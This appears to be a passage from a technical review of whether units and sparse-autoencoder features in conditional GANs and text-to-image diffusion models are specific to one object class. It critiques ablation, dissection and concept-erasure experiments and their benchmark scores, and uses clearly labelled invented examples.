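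Conditional normalisation comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in an artist's style. *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) reports that one network can learn many styles with the same convolutional weights, as long as each style has its own scales and shifts. Miyato and Koyama (2018) used conditional normalisation in a generator for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*.

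In an invented example, a unit's normalised value is 2 on upright shapes, 0.5 on low shapes and −1 on the background. Four labels could turn these values into four different activation maps:

| Invented example: activation after ReLU | Upright shapes | Low shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 (γ = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Label 2 (γ = 1, β = −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label 3 (γ = 1, β = −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
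| Label 4 (γ = −1, β = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Label 2 narrows the unit's active area, label 3 switches the unit off, and label 4 makes it active only where it was inactive under label 1. The unit's input weights are the same in all four cases.

*Image Generation From Small Datasets via Batch Statistics Adaptation* (2019) compares the scales and shifts that an ImageNet generator learned for different classes. Similar classes, such as different birds, had similar values. The paper interprets this as the generator learning a wide range of filters and selecting the useful ones for each class. If so, similar classes probably share many units, but the scales and shifts alone can't show what those units draw.

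### Units that change their concept

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, compared what the same units match under different labels. Their self-conditioned GAN, designed to produce more varied pictures, needs no human labels. It sorts the training photographs into 100 clusters, using features from the discriminator, and trains the generator to imitate the photographs in the cluster whose number it receives. For comparison, the researchers also trained a class-conditioned GAN on human labels. Both used Places365, which contains 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

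Liu and colleagues dissected the generators separately under each of 20 conditions (cluster numbers or class labels), with an IoU cut-off of 0.04. Some units matched people in one cluster and trees in another. Others, including units for water and sky, tended to match the same concept across several conditions. In a layer of 1,024 units, 663 (65%) changed concept in the self-conditioned GAN and 562 (55%) in the class-conditioned one.

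Liu and colleagues describe the changing units as "responsible for drawing" people or trees, but they report no lesions under the separate conditions, so the effects of these units are unknown.

Neither of these GANs uses conditional normalisation. The label enters only at the first layer, as a list of 256 numbers joined to the random input. In the notation used earlier, the later layers compute x = f(r), with the same f for every label. If a unit draws people under one label and trees under another, the other units in its layer must cause the difference, because their activations are the only other input to f. In a generator with conditional normalisation, the later layers also receive the label, so identical activations could become different objects.

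### How much of the change could be noise

Liu and colleagues do not say what they counted as a change of concept. If one deviating label out of 20 was enough, the count would be very sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose no unit ever changes what it does, but each has a 5% chance of being mislabelled under each condition. The chance that all 20 labels agree is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 657 of the 1,024 units would seem to change. With a 4% error rate, about 571 would.

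These figures are close to the published counts of 663 and 562. The actual rule may have been stricter, so this similarity doesn't show that the counts are noise. But without a measured error rate, the number of units that really changed is unknown, and a difference of one percentage point in that rate could explain most of the gap between the two GANs.

Errors of this size are plausible. Both GANs follow a design from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). Its layers of 1,024 units work on grids of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 positions, which are too coarse to follow the outline of a person. Another problem is that a small change can remove a unit's label if its score is near the cut-off. For example, a unit with an IoU for trees of 0.041 under one condition and 0.039 under another would lose its label.

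A unit's label can also change without any error when the mix of objects in the pictures changes. The invented unit M was active on equal shares of the trees and the grass, and it got the label "tree" only because trees covered slightly more of the pictures. If grass covered slightly more in another condition, M would get the label "grass", even though it would still be a shared unit, active on the same share of each class as before.

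The comparison is harder to interpret when a class is completely absent from one condition. A tree unit can't match trees in pictures of indoor swimming pools, and what it matches instead may depend on the threshold. If the researcher recomputes a top-1% threshold for each condition, part of the unit's map is nearly always above it, however weak the activity. A unit that reaches 20 on trees but never exceeds 0.5 indoors could then appear to change from trees to ceilings. With one threshold for all conditions, the same unit would count as inactive indoors. Liu and colleagues don't report which kind of threshold they used.

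Absent classes could also affect the comparison between the two GANs. Many clusters in the self-conditioned GAN correspond to objects, such as people or animals, rather than scenes. If the objects differ more between clusters than between scene classes, more units would change labels, even if the units were no more versatile. The comparison also involves only one trained network of each type.

The units that match people in one cluster and trees in another are stronger evidence against specificity to one class, unless their activity in one of the clusters is very weak. They might have a single function, such as drawing something tall and upright that other units turn into a person or a trunk, but they would still be shared between two classes.

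The water and sky units are good evidence that some concepts are stable across conditions, but a unit labelled "sky" under all 20 conditions could still be active on water in all of them.

### Lesions in a generator of 1,000 classes

The closest later work examines effects as well as activity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness*, studied BigGAN, which draws the 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses conditional normalisation. They started from the fact that, when γ is positive, ReLU lets through only normalised values above

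t = −β / γ

A unit with a lower average t under a label passes more of its activity to the next layer. He et al. ranked the units for each class from lowest average t to highest. Switching off the top-ranked units removed defining features, such as the fur of a Japanese spaniel or the stem of a mushroom, while switching off the bottom-ranked units had almost no visible effect.

He and colleagues also switched off units one at a time, in pictures of each class, and measured how much the Inception-v3 classifier's score for that class fell. The correlation between this drop and the ranking score, averaged over the 1,000 classes, was 0.50, and 0.60 in a deeper version of BigGAN. However, they first smoothed the drops across units with similar ranks, using a window of 51. Smoothing tends to raise correlations, so the result is better evidence about groups of units than about single ones.

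The experiment repeats each lesion under every label, as a test across conditions requires. But He and colleagues summarise the results by class, whereas a claim about specificity needs each unit's results across all classes. The classifier's score is also a narrow measure, because lesioning a unit that draws both the spaniel's fur and the grass behind it could remove the grass without the score reflecting that loss.

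He and colleagues compared the 100 highest-ranked units for each class and found that similar classes shared several, while cars shared almost none with dogs or birds. If each set came from a layer of 1,536 units, two random sets of 100 would share between six and seven on average. The near-zero overlap therefore suggests that BigGAN uses largely different units for cars and for animals.

Changing a single high-ranked unit gave results that differ from those of Liu and colleagues. One unit altered the water in pictures of speedboats and promontories but had no visible effect on pictures of animals. In the other examples too, a unit has either a similar effect under a second label or no effect, and none shows a unit changing unrelated objects under different labels.

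These are selected examples from a different kind of GAN, so they don't refute the finding about people and trees, but they do fit the finding about water. The water unit may be specific to water while contributing to several classes of picture, much as a snow unit in a scene classifier helps identify many snowy scenes.

He and colleagues looked for units that serve every class by listing ten units per class in each layer. When they chose the units by the ranking for the label, no unit was on all 1,000 lists. This is weak evidence against shared units, because a unit that contributes a little to every class might never reach a top ten. When they instead chose the units whose t varied most with the random input, 11 of the 12 layers had between one and five units that were on every list. Editing these units had similar effects on very different classes.

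### Labels in diffusion transformers

Newer class-conditional generators are often diffusion transformers, which compute scales and shifts from a list of numbers called a condition vector. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* that these vectors are nearly parallel for different ImageNet classes. In six models, their cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

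A label can strongly affect a unit even when the condition vectors for different classes are very similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a similarity of 0.995, but if a unit's scale depends only on the second number, one label leaves the unit on and the other switches it off. Each condition vector also includes a code for the denoising step, which is the same for all classes and raises the similarity. Pham and colleagues found most of the variation in only 15 to 20 of the 1,152 dimensions, but they did not test single units.

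*Scaling Diffusion Transformers to 16 Billion Parameters* (2024) describes a model that can send different parts of a picture through different subnetworks, called experts. Across 50 pictures per ImageNet class, the choice of expert depended on position in the picture and the denoising step, but showed no clear pattern by class. Classes therefore seem to share experts, but each expert contains many units, and some of those could still be specific to one class.

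### Repeating the tests under each label

Bau and colleagues ablated tree units in a generator trained only on outdoor church scenes. If a unit affects only trees in that generator, it is specific to trees relative to the other things in church pictures. That is enough for editing church pictures, but in a generator that also draws markets and beaches, the tree units might also help produce people or parasols. The comparison of window removal across five kinds of scene can't show whether a unit stays specific across scenes, because each kind had a separate generator with its own units.

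A conditional generator makes it possible to test the same unit in many kinds of scene:

1. Choose the labels before examining any units, and include some under which the target class is rare or absent. Use the same random inputs for every label.
2. Set one activation threshold per unit, using the pictures from all labels together. For each label, compute the share of each class's pixels where the unit is active. Leave the entry blank if the class covers too few pixels.
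3. Repeat the measurement with new random inputs. The differences between two samples with the same label show how much variation is noise. Count a change of concept only if the difference between labels is clearly larger.
4. Ablate the unit under each label and record the corrected change in every class. Do the same for random units with similar activity.
5. Compare the unit's effects across labels.

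If step 4 uses mean ablation, the mean should come from pictures with the label in question, because the mean over all labels could be a value the unit never takes under that label.

Two invented units show why the last step matters:

| Invented example: change after ablation | Unit E | Unit F |
|---|---|---|
| Trees in parks | −30% | −30% |
| People in parks | 0 | 0 |
| Trees in markets | −30% | 0 |
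| People in markets | 0 | −30% |

In parks, E and F look equally specific to trees. In markets, F also affects only one class, but that class is people, so F is shared between trees and people. Someone could still use F to remove trees from parks, but not from every picture. If markets never contained trees, the entry for trees there would have to stay blank, because readers would wrongly take a zero to mean that E had passed a test there.

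To find out why F changes, a researcher could copy its activations from a market picture into a park picture. If a tree appears, the other units probably determine what F draws. In a generator with conditional normalisation, the later layers also need a label, so the test should use each label in turn. When He and colleagues copied units from one class into a picture of another, they gave the later layers the source class's label to activate them.

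Liu and colleagues have published both of their GANs trained on Places365, so other researchers could check the counts and run the missing ablations. Ablating each of 1,024 units under 20 labels, with 100 pictures per combination, would mean generating about two million pictures. At 100 pictures per second, this would take less than six hours.

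## Evidence from text-to-image diffusion models

Much of the recent work on units in image generators comes from researchers who want to stop a text-to-image model from generating something, such as weapons or a particular painter's style. They need to know what else changes when they remove the target, so they measure off-target effects more often than the GAN studies did. Their results are hard to compare because "neuron" means something different in almost every paper and many tests leave out the classes most likely to share units with the target.

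### What counts as a unit

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 generate images with a U-Net, a network that processes a grid of activations at several levels of detail. Each channel in its convolution layers has one activation per position, as in a GAN generator. The "concept neurons" in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) are outputs of this kind, read after the last convolution in each of the U-Net's residual blocks. A neuron in a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, also has one activation per position. Researchers can lay a map of either kind of activation over the finished image and compare it with the area an object occupies.

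Cross-attention, the step that brings the prompt into the picture, is harder to divide into units. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Three learned matrices produce Q, K and V. Q contains a query, a list of d numbers, for each image position. K and V contain a key and a value for each word or word fragment in the prompt. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1 for each position, so each position receives a mixture of the values, weighted toward the words it matches best.

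A row of the query matrix produces one number per image position, so, like other units, it has a map that can be compared with the outline of a tree. A row of the key or value matrix produces one number per word, so it has no such map. The only way to learn how it affects trees is to alter it and see how the generated images change.

### How researchers find the neurons

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, by Mansi, Kori and colleagues, uses gradients. The method generates a picture from a prompt such as "dog" and computes its CLIP score, S, which measures how well a picture matches a text. It then calculates how much S would change if each weight w in the cross-attention matrices changed slightly, and selects the weights for which

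|∂S/∂w| > mean + 2 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the gradients in the matrix.

By this definition a neuron is a single weight, but the published counts don't fit that definition well. The cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain roughly 30 million weights. If their values followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of them, or hundreds of thousands of weights, would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Mansi and colleagues report only 15 neurons at this threshold, 34 at one standard deviation and 7 at three. The neurons may therefore be much larger parts, perhaps whole attention heads, for which the researchers also show average gradients. A head contains many rows of weights, so it is more likely than a single weight to serve several concepts.

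The selection also uses only the target's prompt, so a neuron can be selected for dogs even if it matters just as much to cats and horses. The search for causal units in GANs had the same limitation.

Comparing prompts is the main alternative. He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts for each concept, such as one that asks for a photo of a gun and a cup and one that asks only for the cup. Their "neurons" are sparse-autoencoder features of the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers before the U-Net starts to draw. They scored each feature i by

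s_i = f_i × mean activation of i

where f_i is the number of word positions at which the feature is active. They kept only features that were active for the prompts with the concept and never active for the matching prompts without it, then chose the ones with the highest scores.

This comparison removes features for "photo" or "cup", but a feature for weapons in general could be mistaken for a gun feature if none of the gun-free prompts mentions a weapon. The choice of prompt pairs can also change which concept the selected feature represents. In all five published pairs for "violence", the difference between the prompts is blood, as in "a bleeding man" and "a man". The selected feature might therefore represent blood, and would then be active for a nosebleed but inactive for a bloodless fistfight. Comparing guns with drills and violence with nosebleeds would be a better test, for the same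 reason that a selectivity score should compare a class with its closest competitor.

Other researchers select neurons to fine-tune so that a model learns a particular new subject. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) calls these concept neurons. They need to influence the subject strongly, but they can also influence other things.

### The same unit at different steps

At each denoising step, the U-Net receives the number of that step, which shifts the units' activations much as a class label does in conditional normalisation. A unit could therefore help place a tree in the early steps and add texture to the grass in the later ones. In an invented example with 50 steps, the result depends on when the researcher switches the unit off:

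| Invented example: change after ablation | Trees | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit off in steps 1 to 10 | −60% | 0 |
| Unit off in steps 11 to 50 | 0 | −30% |
| Unit off in all steps | −60% | −30% |

A test limited to the first ten steps would make this unit look specific to trees. Switching the unit off at every step shows that it affects other classes too, but not at which steps it affects each class.

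Early ablations also have more side effects. A change at step 1 alters the input to the other 49 steps, so a small disturbance can grow into a different composition. If a cat moves or vanishes, that counts as an off-target effect even though the unit may have no particular connection with cats. Switching off random sets of units during the same steps shows how large these side effects are likely to be.

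Some researchers study learned features instead of units, and these features also vary over the steps. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's (2025) method for removing concepts. They found that the features SAeUron ties most strongly to rabbits and to architecture covered only part of the object at any one step, and that the part changed from step to step. SAeUron scores its features separately at each step, which at least makes such changes measurable.

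For their example pictures, Cassano and colleagues altered features only in the last 25 of the 50 steps, which reduces visible flaws. For their scores, they altered features at every step unless they state otherwise. The pictures may therefore show less damage than the scores measure.

Mansi and colleagues also describe their set of concept neurons as changing during fine-tuning. Each time they update the model's weights, a different set of neurons has the largest gradients, so they select the neurons again after every update. This isn't evidence about whether one neuron has different roles at different denoising steps.

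### Switching off the "Van Gogh" and "dog" neurons

Mansi and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had linked to a concept were exclusively responsible for it by setting those neurons' activations to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off the 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed his style but also damaged pictures of unrelated subjects. The model could still draw dogs with the 14 neurons for "dog" switched off.

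The Van Gogh set is not specific to Van Gogh, since it also affects pictures unrelated to him, but it may still be necessary for his style. Dogs appear without the dog set, so it is not necessary for generating them. Whether it is specific to dogs is unknown, because the published pictures for this set show only dogs.

All of this evidence is example images. Mansi and colleagues don't report how many pictures lost the style, how many unrelated pictures were damaged or how many dogs remained. They attribute the Van Gogh result to "neuron multiplexing", meaning that the neurons also hold information about other concepts. But the damage may also arise because zero is an abnormal value for these neurons. Comparing the 23 neurons with random sets, or setting their activations to the mean instead of zero, would help distinguish the two explanations.

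The researchers suggest that dogs still appeared because information about them is spread across the network. Dogs would also still appear if other neurons can compensate when these 14 are off. The set was also small, and turning off a larger one might have removed the dogs along with other animals.

An artist's style is hard to test this way because it affects the whole picture. Researchers can measure what changes outside a tree's outline, but for a style they have to check whether other styles and subjects change. For example, disabling neurons for thick brushstrokes would remove Van Gogh's style, but it would also change images in the styles of many other painters.

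Mansi and colleagues concluded that switching neurons off was not enough and fine-tuned them instead. They tested the result with 300 prompts that asked for various subjects in Van Gogh's style. The score for the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, and the score for the other things in the prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.817. They linked the second drop to subjects such as roses, flowers and trees, and suggested that these are closely associated with Van Gogh because he painted nature so often. The fine-tuning changed weights rather than switching units off, so it isn't a lesion, but the 300-prompt test measures off-target effects better than the example images do.

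### Polysemantic units and learned features

A unit active for both trees and hedges might simply represent foliage, but no such theme connects the unrelated concepts of a polysemantic unit, such as trees and bicycles. One reason for polysemantic units may be that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it uses combinations of units. In a made-up layer with two units, three concepts could have these activations:

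| Invented example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | 3 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 3 |

Neither unit is specific to trees. Switching off unit 1 removes the grass and gives the trees the same activations as water, so the generator might draw a pond where each tree should be. But of these three concepts, only trees use both units at full strength.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations. It takes the activations of all the units at one position, x, and computes

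- v = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)
- z = TopK(v)
- x̂ = W_d z + b

The first line computes a candidate activation for every feature. There are usually many more features than units in the layer. TopK keeps the k largest candidates and sets the rest to zero. The last line rebuilds the original activations by adding the directions of the remaining features, which are the columns of W_d. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b and b_e to make x̂ as close as possible to x.

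In the example, the autoencoder could learn one feature for each row of the table. To remove the trees, a researcher would subtract the tree feature wherever it is active. This would change the trees' activations from 3 and 3 to 0 and 0 and leave the grass's activations at 3 and 0. A feature can therefore be specific to one object class even when no unit in the layer is specific to one.

The tree feature can also fail to be specific to trees. A coarse position on a river bank, half grass and half water, might also have activations of 3 and 3. If the autoencoder is trained to use as few features as possible, it could represent that position with the tree feature, and removing trees would then damage river banks.

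A second problem is feature splitting, where several features may share one concept. The model might then still generate many dogs after a single dog feature is removed. Features need the same tests as units, which measure their activity for every class and how removing them changes every class.

### A single feature in the text encoder

He and colleagues report that one feature can control whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates nudity. In images made from a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts. Suppressing the highest-ranked feature reduced the count to 25, and suppressing the top 20 reduced it only to 17, so most of the effect came from one feature.

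This is strong evidence that the feature influences the target, but the detector count alone doesn't show how. The count would fall if the model drew clothed people, drew fewer people, or showed only their faces. The number of visible feet fell from 42 to 2, which could be because the people wore shoes or because there were fewer people in the images.

To measure what else changed, the researchers generated 3,000 pictures from captions of everyday photographs. The average CLIP score fell only slightly, from 31.34 to 30.97. The FID between the new pictures and those of the original model was 15.85, the lowest among the methods they compared. These averages make general damage unlikely, but they combine results for all subjects. If the feature also helped generate bare skin in harmless pictures, such as those of swimmers or classical statues, a few bad pictures of this kind would hardly change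 the averages.

Their intervention also differs from ablation in that it subtracts a fixed amount of the feature's direction from the text encoder's output for every prompt, even when the feature is inactive. The researchers base this amount on the feature's activation for a list of words about the concept. The everyday captions are therefore a harder test for this intervention than for ablation, which does nothing to an inactive feature. With the top 10 or 20 features, unrelated parts of the pictures changed noticeably at strengths above 1.

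The more serious limitation is that the feature is in the text encoder. Suppressing it is similar to rewording the prompt, and the U-Net can still draw the concept if it receives a different description. The experiment therefore suggests that the text encoder has a fairly separate feature for the concept. It doesn't show that any part of the U-Net is specific to the concept, so it doesn't contradict the results for "Van Gogh" and "dog".

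### How researchers score removal and retention

SAeUron and SAEmnesia use features of the U-Net itself. Both test them on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles, using three scores:

- unlearning accuracy (UA), the share of pictures made from prompts for the target object that a classifier no longer assigns to it
- in-domain retain accuracy (IRA), the share of pictures of the other objects that the classifier still labels correctly
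- cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA), the share of pictures whose style the classifier still labels correctly

To remove an object, Cassano and colleagues replace the activation z_i of its feature with

γ × μ_i × z_i

wherever z_i is above its overall average. Here μ_i is the feature's average activation for the target, and γ is a negative number that they tune for each object. The edit therefore goes further than ablation, which would set the activation to zero. A feature that normally only adds its direction now subtracts it.

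SAEmnesia tries to prevent feature splitting by assigning one feature to each concept during training. An extra term in the training loss,

−log σ(v_c)

is small if the feature assigned to concept c has a high value, v_c, whenever c is present (σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1). This term does not penalise the dog feature for also being active when the picture shows a cat. Another term discourages correlation between object features and style features, but not between two objects. The training therefore concentrates each concept in one feature without directly making that feature specific among objects.

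Baker repeated SAeUron's removal test in SDXL-Turbo and compared it with his own method, ESSI. ESSI ranks features by how much larger a share of the activation they account for inside the target's outline than inside other objects' outlines. The table also includes two methods that change the model's weights. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, and SalUn fine-tunes weights with large gradients. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are from Cassano and colleagues, and those for SDXL-Turbo are from Baker.

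| Model and method | Target removed (UA) | Other objects kept (IRA) | Styles kept (CRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SDXL-Turbo, SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| SDXL-Turbo, ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

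SAEmnesia removes objects about as well as UCE and keeps far more of the others, so targeting its features works better than UCE's broad edit. But the results depend heavily on the set-up. SAeUron keeps 85.6% of the other objects in one experiment and 98.3% in the other. The two experiments differ in the model, the layer, the number of denoising steps and the classifier, so it isn't clear what caused the gap. Baker generated each picture in a single step, so his results also can't show whether a feature's role changes between steps.

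Retention also depends on the test. On UnlearnCanvas, SalUn keeps more of the other objects and styles than either feature method does in the same model. But when Mansi and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity, SalUn increased the FID by 27.31, more than any other method.

Like other averages over many classes, the retention score for objects can hide a large loss in one class. In Baker's experiment it covers 950 pictures, 50 for each of the 19 other objects. If removing dogs ruined half of the cat pictures and no others, the score would still be 97.4%. SAeUron's 98.3% is an average loss of 1.7 points, which adds up to 32 points over the 19 objects. That loss could all fall on one neighbour or be spread evenly, and part of it could be errors that the classifier also makes on unaltered pictures.

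The benchmark also has few classes that closely resemble each other. It includes horses but no donkeys, so a feature used to draw both can still score well as a horse feature. Each picture has one main object, so the test doesn't show how changing a dog feature would affect a cat in the same picture. The classifier only has to recognise the object, so the score may not reflect a large loss of picture quality.

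Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other despite the one-to-one assignment, and they describe dogs and cats as a known difficulty for methods of this type. The interference is more visible when they remove several objects in succession. After nine removals, 92.4% of the removed objects stayed absent, but the average of the two retention scores was only 60.9%, compared with about 90% for single removals. SAeUron's retention average after nine removals was 48.4%. Small off-target effects seem to add up, though some of the nine objects may also be harder than average to remove cleanly.

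### Testing the same features for removal and insertion

Removing a feature might erase horses because the feature supplies something horses need, even if it cannot produce a horse. Baker therefore also used the features he had selected for each object to insert that object. He reports that earlier studies searching for the features of a named concept had scored either removal or insertion, but not both.

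The insertion test starts from a picture of another object, such as bears. SAM 3 outlines the bears, and the model generates the picture again from the same random input, with the directions of the sandwich features added inside the outline. The result is a ratio:

average change in the classifier's raw score for sandwiches / average change in its raw scores for the other 19 objects

A ratio of 1 would mean the edit affects the target's score no more than it affects the other scores. For SAeUron the ratio was between 1.40 and 2.59, depending on how Baker set the strength, and for ESSI it was between 1.57 and 2.64. SAeUron was better at removal, and ESSI with its best setting was slightly better at insertion. The differences are small for a test with 19 pictures per object and one random input for each.

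These ratios are low for a claim of specificity. If an edit raised the score for sandwiches by 10, lowered the score for bears by 10 and left the other scores unchanged, the average change for the 19 objects other than sandwiches would be 10/19 = 0.53, and the ratio would be 19. At a ratio of 2.64, a change of 10 for sandwiches goes with an average change of 3.8 for the other objects, or 72 in total. Replacing the bears explains only a small part of that total.

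But the ratio is also a poor measure of what appears in the picture. A classifier's raw scores can all move together without changing its answer, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the edit added parts of other objects. The ratio also ignores the direction of each change, so an edit that made a picture look less like a sandwich could score well. Counting the pictures in which SAM 3 finds a sandwich, and measuring changes outside the bears' outline, would better test both sufficiency and specificity.

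Baker's tests also apply to sets of features. ESSI may select up to 64 features for one object, and SAeUron's search allows up to 30. Even a perfect result for the set wouldn't show that each feature in it is specific. When he tuned the removal strength, he tried values from −1 to −30, so these tests, like SAEmnesia's, left out plain ablation, which corresponds to 0.

### Entangled concepts

Some concepts may be impossible to remove cleanly because the model represents them in nearly the same way. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measure this with an entanglement coefficient:

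κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts share / volume of the target's region

A concept's region consists of the activations the model has when it draws that concept, plus everything within a fixed distance of them. The researchers record activations at one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through the 50 steps, and average them over all image positions. They estimate κ as the share of the target's samples that are close to at least one sample of a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the median distance between two samples of the target. The estimate is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

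They then derive a lower limit on the side effects of erasing the target:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

ε is the highest probability of drawing the target that the edited model is allowed on any prompt, and γ is the average distance that activations for other concepts move. L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. If a prompt always produced a horse before the edit and does so with a probability of at most ε afterwards, its activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. When other concepts share more of the horse region, more of their activations have to move too. With invented values of κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.5, the average movement is at least 1.52.

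The limit applies to activations, not to visible damage, and it depends on the assumption about L. The regions also don't account for anything the model could use elsewhere to separate two concepts. Wang and colleagues note that one layer alone doesn't determine the picture, because the U-Net also passes information around that layer.

The estimate of κ can also be high when a single feature would separate two concepts well. Suppose that activations for horses and donkeys vary in the same way along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that their averages differ by 5 along one of those directions. A threshold on that direction would tell the two apart more than 99% of the time. Two horses would typically be about 14 apart, and a horse and a donkey about 15. With enough samples, nearly every horse would therefore have some donkey within the median distance, and κ would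 be close to 1. A high κ shows that the activations overlap by this measure of distance, but there could still be a feature specific to horses.

The measured damage to neighbouring concepts doesn't depend on the theory. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods and found none that both erased the target thoroughly and preserved its neighbours. Across five targets, STEREO removed the target from 99.8% of pictures whose prompts named it but scored only 18.0 out of 100 for preserving neighbours. SEOT, which edits the text embeddings, scored 85.1 for neighbours but left horses and other targets easier to obtain through prompts that only describe their usual surroundings. STEREO's score for neighbours was lower for targets with higher κ, falling from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs.

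Some of this damage may be desirable, since a model that has forgotten dogs should not draw labradors. Wang and colleagues list puppies and labradors among the neighbours of dogs, and mares and foals among those of horses. If the preservation score covers the same neighbours, the low score for dogs partly reflects successful erasure, and the trend with κ may partly reflect how many neighbours belong to the target class. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 estimated for horses. The relevant result for specificity is the loss of donkeys and zebras, both of which STEREO visibly degraded in the published examples.

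Several other observations point to the same kind of sharing. When Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to forget dogs without a term that protects other concepts, cats also came out worse in their four sample pictures, while mountains and rocks did not. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes some loss of related concepts, especially among fine-grained classes, even with methods that limit the edit to the target's region.

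The sharing doesn't have to come from the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found overlapping text representations for nine of ten concepts in SDXL, but no measurable overlap for the five they checked in FLUX, which uses a different text encoder. Erasing a concept from FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts more than it damaged others. This is another reason to test the image-generating network, even when a feature in the text encoder appears specific to one class.

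Most of these experiments change weights or steer the whole model, so they show that current methods have trouble separating horses from donkeys, but they don't identify a particular shared unit. STEREO may impair donkey generation because it edits too broadly, and a smaller intervention in the same model might avoid this.

### Do features do better than units?

The evidence indirectly favours features over neurons. In the example images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, intervening on the neurons for "Van Gogh" damages unrelated pictures, and intervening on those for "dog" fails to remove dogs. In the same model, intervening on a single SAEmnesia feature removes its object in most cases and leaves over 90% of the pictures of other objects recognisable. However, the two studies differ in layer, targets, intervention strength and how they measure damage, and only SAEmnesia's features were trained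 with labels.

A direct comparison of channels and features would use one layer of one model. A researcher would rank each group by the same score, then adjust the number of channels and features until both sets remove the same share of the dogs. Otherwise, the set that removes fewer dogs would probably also change everything else less, and so look more specific. Both interventions should set activations to zero over the same denoising steps, with random channels and random features as controls.

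The prompts should include cats, wolves and foxes as well as unrelated objects, and some should ask for a dog and a cat together. A segmentation model could then measure the loss in each class separately. Labradors and puppies would count as part of the target.

The test also needs to control for the autoencoder itself. If a method replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, reconstruction errors can damage every class before anyone removes a feature. Baker avoids this by subtracting only the selected features' contribution and leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. It would also help to train a second autoencoder from a different random start and repeat the test on its best dog features. If removing one set of features left cats intact and removing the other did not, the result would reflect the particular autoencoder more than how the model draws dogs.
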